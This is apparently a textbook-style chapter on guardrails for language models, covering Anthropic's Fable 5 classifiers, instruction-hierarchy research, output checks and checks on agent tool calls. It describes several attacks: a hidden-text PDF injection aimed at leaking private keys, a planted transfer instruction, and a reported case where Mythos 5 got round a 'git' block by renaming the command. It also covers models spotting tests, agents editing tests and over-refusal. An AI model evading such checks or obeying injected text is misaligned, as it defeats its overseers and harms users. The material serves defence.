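Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" sent a conversation to Opus 4.8. A day later, Fable 5 answered it normally. Anthropic had expected such complaints. It said it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner, and that it would narrow them over time.

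The figure of under 5 per cent includes requests that the classifiers correctly flagged, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and the rate varies greatly with the type of work.

| Type of work | Who measured it | Share that triggered the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | About 8% |
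| Programming trials in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | 20.9% |
| Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | The test's evaluators | About 35% |
| Conversations designed to elicit misuse | Anthropic | Over half |

A security engineer might see several fallbacks a day, though a novelist might never see one. A user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious because, according to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. The same check may then trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation.

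False alarms can also cost customers money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those that its biology classifier stops. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and it says the areas where it charges have the fewest false positives.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the strictness. He argues that Anthropic would never have offered Mythos 5 to the public without safeguards, so the alternative to Fable 5 was using Opus 4.8 all the time. On this view, a user who falls back to Opus in 5 per cent of cases is still better off in the other 95 per cent. That seems right for most people, but a biologist gains little, because nearly all of their questions go to Opus anyway.

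### The difficulty of measuring Fable 5

Outside testers didn't know which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how several of them handled this. They could count Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, which measures what a customer gets, or count them as failures. They couldn't test Mythos 5 instead because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

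The testing company Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback answers. On its overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14 per cent with them and 74.92 without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, excluding them lowered its score from 93.18 per cent to 55.56 and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38 per cent of the questions.

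Leaving out the flagged tasks doesn't solve the problem either. On the Agents' Last Exam tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8 per cent, compared with 15.8 for Opus 4.8 and 23.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the classifiers had removed many of the scientific tasks from this sample, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5 compares on the whole test.

Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks and false alarms. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on the model because it didn't want to hand over its private questions.

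The classifiers' effect on Fable 5's performance depends heavily on the subject. By Anthropic's own figures for programming tests, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a fifth of Fable 5's trials fell back, Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7. On cybersecurity tasks, the classifiers consistently intervene, so Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

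### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The first version of the system card also described a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier large language models, for example by designing specialised chips. The safeguard would make Claude less effective at such work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without switching to another model or notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic later replaced the passage, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

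These methods intervene at different places. Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. Steering changes the model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the software replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a fixed list of numbers associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In LoRA, a common version, a large table of weights W becomes

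W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the two together have 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. A server can add such a small supplement for some requests and leave it out for others.

Anthropic's critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Understanding AI reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found it "shockingly hostile". Researchers who got a poor answer about training a model could not have known whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had intervened. Anthropic gave way on the evening after the launch, announcing that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in the other areas.

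Mowshowitz gives a plausible reason for the original design. A visible fallback shows attackers which wordings the classifier catches, so they can keep rewording a request until it passes. The developer then has to make the classifier broader, which produces more false alarms. A hidden intervention can be narrower. He still considers the hidden design a serious mistake, because many more users would have worried about interference than would have experienced it. He thinks openly switching to a weaker model in ten times as many cases would do less damage.

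The hidden safeguard had two parts, a detector and a response to detections, and only the detector could count as a guardrail. Anthropic wrote in the original passage, which Mowshowitz also quotes, that it would keep improving the precision of its "detection methods", so something had to identify the relevant requests. If that detector ran on each request, separately from the generation, it met the four conditions, since it applied a stated policy and its result changed what happened next. The response altered the prompt, the activations or the effective weights, and so changed the probabilities of the answer itself. It therefore belongs with prompt design and training, although Anthropic applied it only while the model was in use.

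The revised system card describes the first version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It adds that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and that Anthropic saw apparent distress in the model's output. The launched version did not increase this apparent distress. A fallback avoids such side effects because it changes neither model.

None of the four conditions requires a developer to tell users about a check, so a secret filter can still be a guardrail. Disclosure still matters because users who know about a block can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. If they aren't told that an answer was deliberately weakened, they may rely on it.

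### Fable 5.1

Anthropic suspended access to both models after the launch and later restored it. On 1 September 2026 it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new pair reports that the cyber safeguards now have a narrower policy, which allows anyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It also reports that the classifiers are more accurate, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

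The help page now lists frontier model development as a fourth area with a visible fallback, alongside offensive cybersecurity, biology and distillation. Flagged questions about biology go to Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8.

Descriptions of the unrestricted version are still inconsistent. The summary of the new system card says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but a later passage says it has none. Customers without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can still benefit from its capabilities through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Claude Security is available to every Claude Enterprise customer, and its limited purpose partly substitutes for the classifiers that Fable relies on elsewhere.

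Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Whether a well-aligned model needs guardrails

Better training could in principle make guardrails unnecessary. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A guardrail is useful only if the model would otherwise do something that the policy forbids.
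2. A well-aligned model would not do anything that a reasonable policy forbids.
3. A guardrail on a well-aligned model therefore adds only cost, delay and false alarms.

The claim about usefulness is roughly right for a single request, but a check can also provide evidence. A bank may have to show an auditor that no answer contained a full card number, and a log of checked answers is better evidence than confidence in the model.

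The claim about well-aligned models is weaker, because what a policy forbids often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same request to exploit a flaw in a server program may be legitimate work for a Glasswing partner and a crime for someone else. Better values wouldn't help the model identify the user. The user could state their role, but Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly worse than Mythos Preview at resisting claims of authority it couldn't verify. A check outside the model can look the user up in a list of approved customers.

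The argument also depends on developers being able to tell when a model is well aligned. AISI asked Mythos 5 to distinguish records of real use from artificial copies made for a test, and it was right 84 per cent of the time. A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have changed its overall conclusions, but expects the problem to become more important.

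Ramnauth and colleagues compare guardrails to the external safety layers that engineers add to robots. Engineers add these layers even when the robot's controller is very good, and don't regard them as a criticism of it, because sensors are imperfect, surroundings are unpredictable and small errors can build up. The comparison has limits, since a rule such as "stay away from the stove" is much easier to check than "don't give investment advice", and many checks on language models are themselves trained models that make mistakes.

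The argument is most convincing for minor harms. NeMo's moderation raised the share of harmful prompts that gpt-3.5-turbo blocked from 93 to 99 per cent, and the gain would have been even smaller with a better model. False alarms don't decline in the same way, since they depend on harmless traffic. As models improve, a filter for mild rudeness will eventually annoy more customers than it protects. A filter that blocks help with a biological weapon could remain worthwhile even on a very good model, because a single failure could do so much harm.

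### Whether guardrails hide misalignment

Critics can also object from the opposite direction, that guardrails make a badly behaved model look acceptable:

1. A guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. Any harmful tendency in the model therefore persists and will show wherever the check is missing or fails.
3. People who see only the checked output will underestimate this tendency, so the developer has less reason to correct it.
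4. Guardrails therefore hide misalignment without curing it.

Guardrails by definition leave a model's weights unchanged, and Anthropic's tests support the claim that their protection doesn't persist once they are removed. With its classifiers running, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, but without them it was only about level with Opus 4.8.

A guardrail can also fail because the model works around it. In Anthropic's internal use, a security check was supposed to stop Mythos 5 from running commands such as "git", a program that manages versions of code. Mythos 5 stored the word "git" under the name "G" and used that instead. Such attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored. But a check that matches a word is designed for a model that isn't trying to avoid it, so the guardrail's reliability depends partly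 on the model's alignment, which the guardrail is supposed to supplement.

Whether people underestimate the problem depends on who tests the model and whether they can test it without guardrails. Anthropic tested the bare Mythos 5 model, AISI tested a pre-release version of it, and the system card includes unflattering results from both, so here the guardrails didn't hide the model's tendencies from the developer. A log of blocked answers can also reveal a problem that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The concern is more serious for outsiders. The independent testers of Fable 5 had no access to the bare model, and a customer who judged it by its answers about hacking would mostly have been judging answers from Opus 4.8.

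The 2024 findings on the first few tokens also suggest that training can cover up a harmful tendency, as a guardrail does, rather than remove it as the word "cure" implies. A model that reliably begins with "I can't help with that" looks cured in an ordinary test, but it may complete the harmful answer if someone else writes the opening. Developers need to test the model without its guardrails, and also from starting points where its trained refusal has already failed.

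## Guardrails and prompt design

An instruction in the bank's system prompt makes a breach less likely, but it doesn't detect the breaches that still happen. The bank's developers may be tempted to put every rule there because the prompt is easy to edit and applies to every conversation.

### An instruction is more input

Suppose the bank's system prompt contains the sentence "Never reveal a full card number". The model weighs this sentence together with the conversation, the fetched records and the customer's latest message. If s is the system prompt, x the rest of the input and y an answer, the instruction affects only

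P(y | s, x)

A sentence in the system prompt that forbids card numbers lowers the probability of answers containing them. A later message can raise that probability again, for example if the customer writes that they have lost their glasses and need the number spelled out. An output check applies the rule to the finished answer, which no program does when the rule is only in the system prompt.

The application marks each type of message with special tokens, which helps the model tell the bank's text from the customer's. But the markers are input too, and the model has to learn what they mean. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that the published template for DeepSeek's R1 put the system message in front of the conversation without a marker. R1 did poorly on many of their tests.

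### How training gives instructions priority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed ranking the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above anything a tool returns. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's assistant should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for one dollar.

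They used two methods to make training examples:

1. For compatible instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers put the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. Where a system message set a rule such as "never give legal advice", they sometimes generated answers repeatedly until a separate model call confirmed that one obeyed the rule.

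GPT-3.5 Turbo became up to 63 per cent more robust on the main tests, and up to 34 per cent more robust against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training. But it also wrongly refused more often on two sets of harmless messages designed to look like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without any special training, worked far less well. The rule that system messages come first is then only another instruction, which the model can also fail to follow.

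OpenAI has since added a level. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the current order as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI writes the system message, and the bank's standing instructions go into the developer message. The intended rule is easy to state with sets. Let B₀ be all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that the i-th instruction allows, starting from the highest rank. Then

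Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

In the bank example, C₁ contains the answers without a full card number. If the customer asks for Spanish, some answers satisfy both instructions, and the model should pick one of those. If the customer asks for the full number, no answer satisfies both, and the model should disregard the request. The application doesn't compute these sets, and training only makes the model more likely to answer as if they had been computed.

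Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model, which wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it within a fixed number of attempts. A short Python program then graded GPT-5-Mini's answers to the final message. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The trained model did slightly worse on general chat quality, winning 66 per cent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71 per cent.

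The hierarchy also limits what the bank can change. OpenAI has a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A user who asks for a "roast" can generally get one despite the default against abuse, but no system prompt should get the model to give instructions for building a bomb.

### How reliably models follow system prompts

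In early 2025, models often failed to follow the system message even in simple conflicts with the user's message. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 prompts. The six models tested satisfied a single requirement 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time when nothing contradicted it. In a conflict, they followed the system message only 9.6 to 45.8 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. The models were also biased towards some requirements. For example, when the user's message contained both requirements, with no ranking between them, all six favoured lower-case text over capitals.

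These results exaggerate the problem for a bank, because models follow some rules more reliably than others. GPT-4o followed the system message in 40.8 per cent of these conflicts, but a slightly earlier version gave the right response 85.6 per cent of the time when Mu and colleagues tested it on a game in which players try to extract a secret code or trick the model into granting access. Unlike a rule about a secret, a rule about sentence counts looks like a preference that a user might reasonably change.

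Mu and colleagues also wrote 239 test messages for 14 system prompts based on real ones. Some messages fitted the prompt and others conflicted with it, but none used technical tricks. GPT-4o passed 65.3 per cent of the tests and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, passed 83.3 per cent. In another experiment, they gave models one to 20 rules of the form "if the user does this, output that". Even without conflicts or attacks, every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected contained 5.1 testable rules on average.

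Newer models do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 configurations of models five times each. The system prompt set a rule, and a single user message asked for something that would break it. The models kept to the rule 84.6 per cent of the time on average, and the best configurations about 98 per cent. With harmless messages that didn't conflict with the rule, the average was 96.6 per cent, so most of the failures came from the conflict. The results varied with the type of rule:

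| What the system prompt restricts | Average of 32 configurations | GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Details of a tool call, such as its target | 91.5% | 100% | 95.7% | 76.6% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 97.9% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 64.8% |
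| Disclosure of information | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 70.7% |
| Whether the model may call a tool at all | 71.0% | 100% | 81.6% | 41.3% |

The card-number rule falls under disclosure, a category that includes tests with customer data in the model's input. Disclosure was GPT 5.4's weakest category, though it still passed about 21 in every 22 tests. The bank's rule on investment advice is a topic restriction, the kind of rule models follow best.

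McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company. The newest models they tested, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The user messages in their tests came from fixed templates, and a person who adapts to each refusal would probably succeed more often, as the human attackers did against GPT-5-Mini.

Models still have difficulty with complicated rules and with images. In *IFHierBench* (2026), which tests requirements nested inside other requirements, GPT-5.5 satisfied 86.7 per cent of prompts without nesting and 49.3 per cent of those with one level of nesting. This suggests avoiding system prompts full of exceptions to exceptions. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tests system messages in conversations with images and finds that rules about visual content are the hardest for almost all models. A bank whose customers upload photographs of letters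 should test those uploads separately.

### One rule, three ways

The bank could enforce "never reveal a full card number" by any of the three methods.

| | Training | System prompt | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Whoever can train the model, using examples of good answers | The assistant's developers, in a sentence | An engineer, in code |
| What a change costs | New examples, a training run and a repeat of the safety tests | A minute of editing and a repeat of the tests on other subjects | A few lines of code and a rerun on stored answers |
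| What it misses | Requests too unlike the examples | Requests that outweigh the instruction | Numbers in a form the code doesn't recognise |
| How the bank would know it failed | By searching the answers | By searching the answers | By a wider search of the answers; successful blocks are in the log |

For training, each example would combine a customer record, a request for the card number and an answer that gives only the last four digits. Guo and colleagues used similar tasks, including one about a secret PIN and one called "no-CC", which presumably forbids credit card numbers. A model trained only on such examples may learn to refuse whenever a card comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. The bank would likewise need examples in which a customer asks which card paid for a train ticket and the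 model answers.

The wording of a system prompt strongly affects how often models follow it. McCauley and colleagues compared a plainly stated rule with a version that also covered encoded text and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent, but the gain varied by model. Qwen 3's compliance rose from 33.1 to 70.6 per cent, while Grok 4.20's stayed at about 96. Using the fuller wording, the bank could write, "Never reveal a full card number, in digits, words or any code, even if the customer says an exception applies".

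The output check is the digit pattern and checksum described earlier. It reads one answer at a time, so a customer could get around it by asking for the first eight digits and then the other eight in the next message. The model might detect this because its input includes the whole conversation. If a customer's persuasive story gets the model to print the number in one answer, the check still catches it because it doesn't read the story.

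The check is also easier to revise safely. An engineer can run the new version on last month's answers and see which verdicts change. Testing a new system prompt requires generating new answers, and because sampling varies, these may differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the edit. For this rule, the bank should use both the instruction and the check. Training a model specially would cost much more, and the bank would still need a way to find leaks.

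### A thousand turns

An instruction has to work every time the subject comes up. If the model follows it with probability p on each turn, and the turns are independent, the probability of n turns without a breach is pⁿ. For a rule that holds 99.9 per cent of the time,

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so 1,000 turns pass without a breach only about 37 per cent of the time. To raise this to 99 per cent, the failure rate per turn would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. A test would need several hundred thousand turns to confirm such a low rate.

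Real turns aren't independent. Most customers never ask for a card number, and failures probably cluster around certain wordings. A bank could go months without a breach until somebody finds one of those wordings and can use it repeatedly. Long conversations may also weaken an instruction. Mu and colleagues filled conversations with examples of unrelated tasks and found that a model they had trained strayed from its system prompt more often as the number of earlier turns grew.

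The pattern check gives the same result for every copy of a number, so a customer can't get past it by repetition alone and has to find a new format. A check that uses a trained classifier has its own error rate, and the calculation applies to that rate too.

### Prompts inside guardrails

A written policy is a prompt for the classifier, which applies it to the text being checked just as the assistant applies its system prompt to the conversation. If the bank writes "flag investment advice" without defining the term, the classifier has to classify "many customers like this fund" without a rule that clearly covers it.

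Checking an answer separately is still easier than writing one that follows the rules. The assistant has to interpret the question, find the facts, write politely and follow every rule, while the judge has to answer one question about a finished text. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers in their tests. For each system prompt, it received a grading prompt that highlighted the relevant rules. Its grades matched the researchers' on 94 per cent of a sample of 134 answers. As an assistant, the same model followed the rules in only 65.3 per cent of the handwritten tests. The two percentages measure different things, and people had picked out the rules for the judge, but a model can evidently detect many breaches that it would commit itself.

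A judge can also have its own context. The bank's code can give it the draft answer and the policy without the 40 messages in which the customer argued for an exception. The judge still needs the customer's latest question to interpret a short answer.

The text under review may contain instructions too, for example if a customer gets the assistant to end its answer with "This reply has been approved". Wallace and colleagues distinguish open-ended assistants from narrow tasks such as translation or summarising, in which the model should treat all the supplied text as data. Judging is a narrow task. None of the customer's instructions are addressed to the judge, so it doesn't have to decide which are legitimate. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers put the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message, and a judge's prompt should do the same.

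The third advantage is that ordinary code can act on the verdict. Once the judge returns "violation", the application withholds the draft, and no wording in the conversation can override that code. This advantage disappears if the second call rewrites the text and the application sends the result without checking it. Mu and colleagues had a model edit its own answers to follow the system prompt better. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the pass rate rose from 61.9 to 69.8 per cent on the tests with distracting examples, but fell from 55.5 to 51.5 per cent on the secret-code game.

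A separate judge can still be wrong. It may miss the same errors as the assistant, especially if both are the same model, and it can't compensate for a badly written policy. The bank has to test the policy's wording on labelled answers, as it would test a system prompt. But it can improve the judge's prompt without changing the assistant's drafts.

### What prompts do better

Tone, scope and helpful redirection belong in the system prompt, because rejecting a cold or confusing answer doesn't produce a better one. In an example from Mu and colleagues, the user of a sales email assistant wants to write to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o's response described the kind of email it could write and included a request for the details it would need. A filter with a prepared refusal would have left the user with no next step.

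Instructions can also cover situations that nobody listed. Suppose a bank customer writes that her mother has died and asks what happens to her mother's standing orders. The bank may have no policy for this conversation, but the model can still apply the instruction "be considerate, and explain the next practical step". A classifier for inconsiderate answers would need a definition that covered bereavement, debt, fraud and everything else customers write about.

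Good instructions can also reduce unwanted behaviours that a model picked up from its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested Claude models for such behaviours and found that Anthropic's published system prompts made them much less common but did not eliminate them. An instruction that prevents most bad drafts is useful even with a check in place, because when the check blocks a draft, the customer waits longer or gets no answer.

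Exact wording is one exception. McCauley and colleagues also tested a version of each rule that specified the wording of the model's refusal. Average compliance fell from 93.2 per cent without the script to 85 per cent with it, because the model had to follow the rule and also reproduce the scripted refusal. If the bank's lawyers require a particular sentence, the application should add it in code.

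### Choosing between an instruction and a check

Where a rule should go, in the prompt or in a guardrail, depends largely on whether a program or a separate model can detect a breach from the text and whether the bank could tolerate a single breach.

| | One breach is tolerable | One breach is not tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| **The text shows the breach** | An instruction, perhaps with a check that only logs. Example: "Address customers formally" | An instruction and a check that blocks or masks. Example: "Never reveal a full card number" |
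| **The text doesn't show the breach** | An instruction, with employees reading a sample of answers. Example: "Mention the cheapest suitable account first" | Neither is enough: remove the data or the tool, or require a person's approval. Example: "Never reveal another customer's balance" |

The sentence "Your balance is 812 euros" looks the same whether the account belongs to the person asking or to a neighbour. An output check could catch the disclosure of a neighbour's balance only if it also had the login and the account record. It would be simpler for the bank's code to refuse to fetch the neighbour's record.

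Some rule violations are easier to detect than others. A program can recognise most card numbers almost perfectly, but people disagree about where an explanation of a fund becomes a recommendation. Before the bank relies on a judge to detect investment advice, it should measure how often the judge agrees with compliance staff. If they often disagree, the rule belongs in the bottom row, and the safest course is to hand questions about particular investments to a licensed adviser.

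## Guardrails where there is no chat

A customer who gets a strange answer from the bank's assistant can ignore it, ask again or complain, but a program that receives a wrong figure will use it. The bank may learn of the mistake only when an underpaid supplier asks for the rest of the money. The checks therefore have to catch the errors that a reader would have noticed. However, the output in these applications is often a number, a piece of code or a tool call, which software can check more exactly than prose.

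### Data extraction and automated workflows

Suppose the bank offers small companies a service that reads their suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments. A model turns each invoice into a record, and an ordinary program schedules the payment. One invoice has three lines:

| Item | Quantity | Unit price (€) | Line total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamps | 3 | 40.00 | 120.00 |
| Toner | 1 | 85.50 | 85.50 |
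| Boxes of paper | 2 | 17.25 | 34.50 |

The printed total is 240.00 euros, but the model writes 204.00. The record passes schema validation because 204.00 is a number with two decimal places in the right field. A consistency rule catches the error by comparing the fields with each other:

|Σ qᵢpᵢ − total| ≤ 0.01

Here qᵢ is the quantity on line i, pᵢ is the unit price, and the 0.01 allows for rounding. The difference is 36 euros, so the program holds the payment. Someone may have swapped two neighbouring digits, since that always changes a whole number by a multiple of nine, and 36 is four times nine.

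A full version of the rule would include tax, delivery and discounts. The rule works only if the model copies the total from the page. If the model leaves out the line for paper and adds up the remaining lines itself, the record shows a total of 205.50, which matches its lines, so the rule misses the error. The bank should tell the model to copy the printed total and leave the addition to code.

The rule also can't detect a wrong account number, because the number has no arithmetic connection to the prices. The program can instead compare it with the one the company last used for this supplier. If they differ, an employee should phone the supplier, because criminals often send genuine-looking invoices with their own account details.

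No customer is waiting for a reply, so the bank can hold a doubtful invoice for hours, which would be impossible in a conversation. But someone has to review the held invoices, or the check will prevent wrong payments but cause late ones.

Some workflow products now include ready-made checks. destinationCRM's *Zapier Launches AI Guardrails* describes steps that a company can add to an automated workflow in Zapier, a service that connects business applications. A step can check for more than 30 types of personal information, for prompt injection and jailbreaks, or for toxic language. It returns a structured result, which the workflow uses to block the text, send it down another path or pass it to an employee. None of these checks would detect the wrong total, because that requires a consistency rule specific to invoices, which the bank has to write itself.

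In an ordinary Zapier workflow, the check is a fixed step, so it runs every time. In Zapier's agents, according to destinationCRM, the check is a tool that the agent "is instructed to use" before acting on AI output. It runs only if the model follows that instruction, so it is as reliable as an instruction in a system prompt.

### Answers from retrieved documents

The bank also receives questions by email. A model writes the answers from retrieved pages, and a program emails them overnight. The program should check the pages for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and check each answer for unsupported claims before sending it.

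Meta's LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of guardrails for agents, and one of its checks covers incoming documents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a PDF with white text on a white background. The hidden text is an instruction to reveal the entire document, including private keys, and send it to an attacker. A person who opens the PDF can't see the instruction, but software that extracts the text passes it to the model with everything else.

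The check, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier with 86 million parameters, and the application can drop any page that it flags. In Meta's own test on English text, it caught 97.5 per cent of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts, compared with 21.2 per cent for its predecessor. Meta also gave the new version a narrower task. The predecessor was meant to detect any attempt to change the model's goal, which caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted. PromptGuard 2 looks for explicit techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. It could easily miss a polite request on a product page to include a certain web link in every answer.

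A judge model can decide whether the pages support each claim in the answer, as in NeMo's fact-checking. Ordinary code can do part of the job by looking up every figure in the pages. If the savings page lists 2.1 per cent on balances up to 10,000 euros and the draft gives 2.4 per cent, the code stops the email. If the draft gives 2.1 per cent for every balance, the figure matches, and only a check of the sentence's meaning can find the mistake.

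A support check also depends on the pages being right. If someone plants a false telephone number in the document store, an answer that repeats it will pass the check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a PDF contains an instruction for the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The model repeats the instruction in its summary, and an employee may act on it. The paper recommends scanning both the input and the output for such instructions.

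### Code generation

Generated code is easier to check than most text because a computer can try it out before anyone relies on it. The bank's programmers should put it through three steps:

1. Compile it, which finds grammatical errors and, in many languages, calls to functions that don't exist.
2. Test it by running it on inputs for which the right result is known.
3. Scan it with a program that reads the code without running it and looks for patterns known to be dangerous.

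Chennabasappa and colleagues show why testing is not enough. A programmer asks for a way to filter users by email domain, and the agent copies a popular example from the web:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"`

This line of code builds a database query by joining the user's text to a command. It compiles, and it gives the right result for an ordinary entry such as "%@example.com", where the percent sign stands for any text. But someone who enters a quotation mark followed by their own condition can change the query, for example to return every user in the database. A scanner can recognise the pattern and reject the code. The agent then rewrites the code until it passes the user's text to the database separately from the command.

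In a test on hand-labelled code samples, LlamaFirewall's scanner, CodeShield, found 79 per cent of the insecure samples, and 96 per cent of its warnings were correct. CodeShield works as a cascade, and at Meta the fast layer settles about 90 per cent of cases in under 70 milliseconds.

Running a test means running the generated code, so the bank should run tests in a sandbox. It should also store the tests where the agent can't edit them. Otherwise the agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test.

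### Why the tool call becomes the unit to check

An agent affects the world through its tool calls. It can write "I'll just look at your balance" and then propose a transfer, which a filter that checks only the sentence will miss. The call is also easier to check than the sentence because it consists of a function name and a list of arguments.

Suresh and Gao (2026) argue in *AgentCap* that agents often combine choosing an action with determining whether it is authorised, two decisions that conventional security keeps separate. The model has to choose the action, but if it also holds a password that works for the whole session, anyone who can influence its choice can use the password.

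Suppose the bank now lets its assistant make transfers. A customer writes, "Send Anna Weber 85 euros for the tickets if I have enough in my account." The agent fetches the balance and the latest transactions. In the description of one incoming payment, a stranger has written that the bank must return 850 euros to a certain account. The model falls for this and proposes a transfer of 850 euros to the stranger. The bank's code then checks the call before carrying it out:

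1. **Permitted tool.** The customer asked for a transfer, so the agent may use the transfer function for this task. The call passes.
2. **Valid arguments.** The amount is a positive number, the recipient's account number has the right check digits, and the money comes from an account that belongs to the customer. The call passes again.
3. **Limit.** The bank allows the assistant to transfer 1,000 euros a day, and the customer has made no other transfers today. The call still passes.
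4. **Origin.** The recipient and the amount must come from the customer's own message or from the list of saved payees. This account number appears only in the transaction description, so the code refuses the transfer.
5. **Human approval.** If the call had passed, the app would have shown the recipient and the amount to the customer and waited for confirmation. It should take both from the call itself, because the model's summary might still describe a payment of 85 euros to Anna.

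AgentCap includes an origin check of this kind. The developer lists the trusted sources and the arguments that must come from them. In Suresh and Gao's example banking policy, the recipient is the only such argument. If smuggled text left Anna as the recipient but changed 85 euros to 850, the payment would pass the origin check, so the bank should require the amount to come from a trusted source too.

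A strict origin check also blocks some legitimate payments. If the customer writes "Pay the attached invoice", the account number appears only in a document that somebody else wrote. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that can influence a decision from the authority to act on it. In this case, the invoice can supply the account number, but only the customer can authorise the payment. The bank could therefore ask the customer to confirm such payments and show clearly that the number came from the invoice.

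An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang mention queued actions whose approval someone has since withdrawn. They also mention calls whose acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent doesn't know whether the call worked. If the agent then repeats a transfer, the customer may pay twice. In the AgentCap example, an authorisation covers one call and expires after 30 seconds.

Asking users for approval too often creates a different risk, because they start approving requests without reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest skipping approval for harmless read-only actions, asking for a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible.

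### LlamaFirewall: a classifier over the agent's steps

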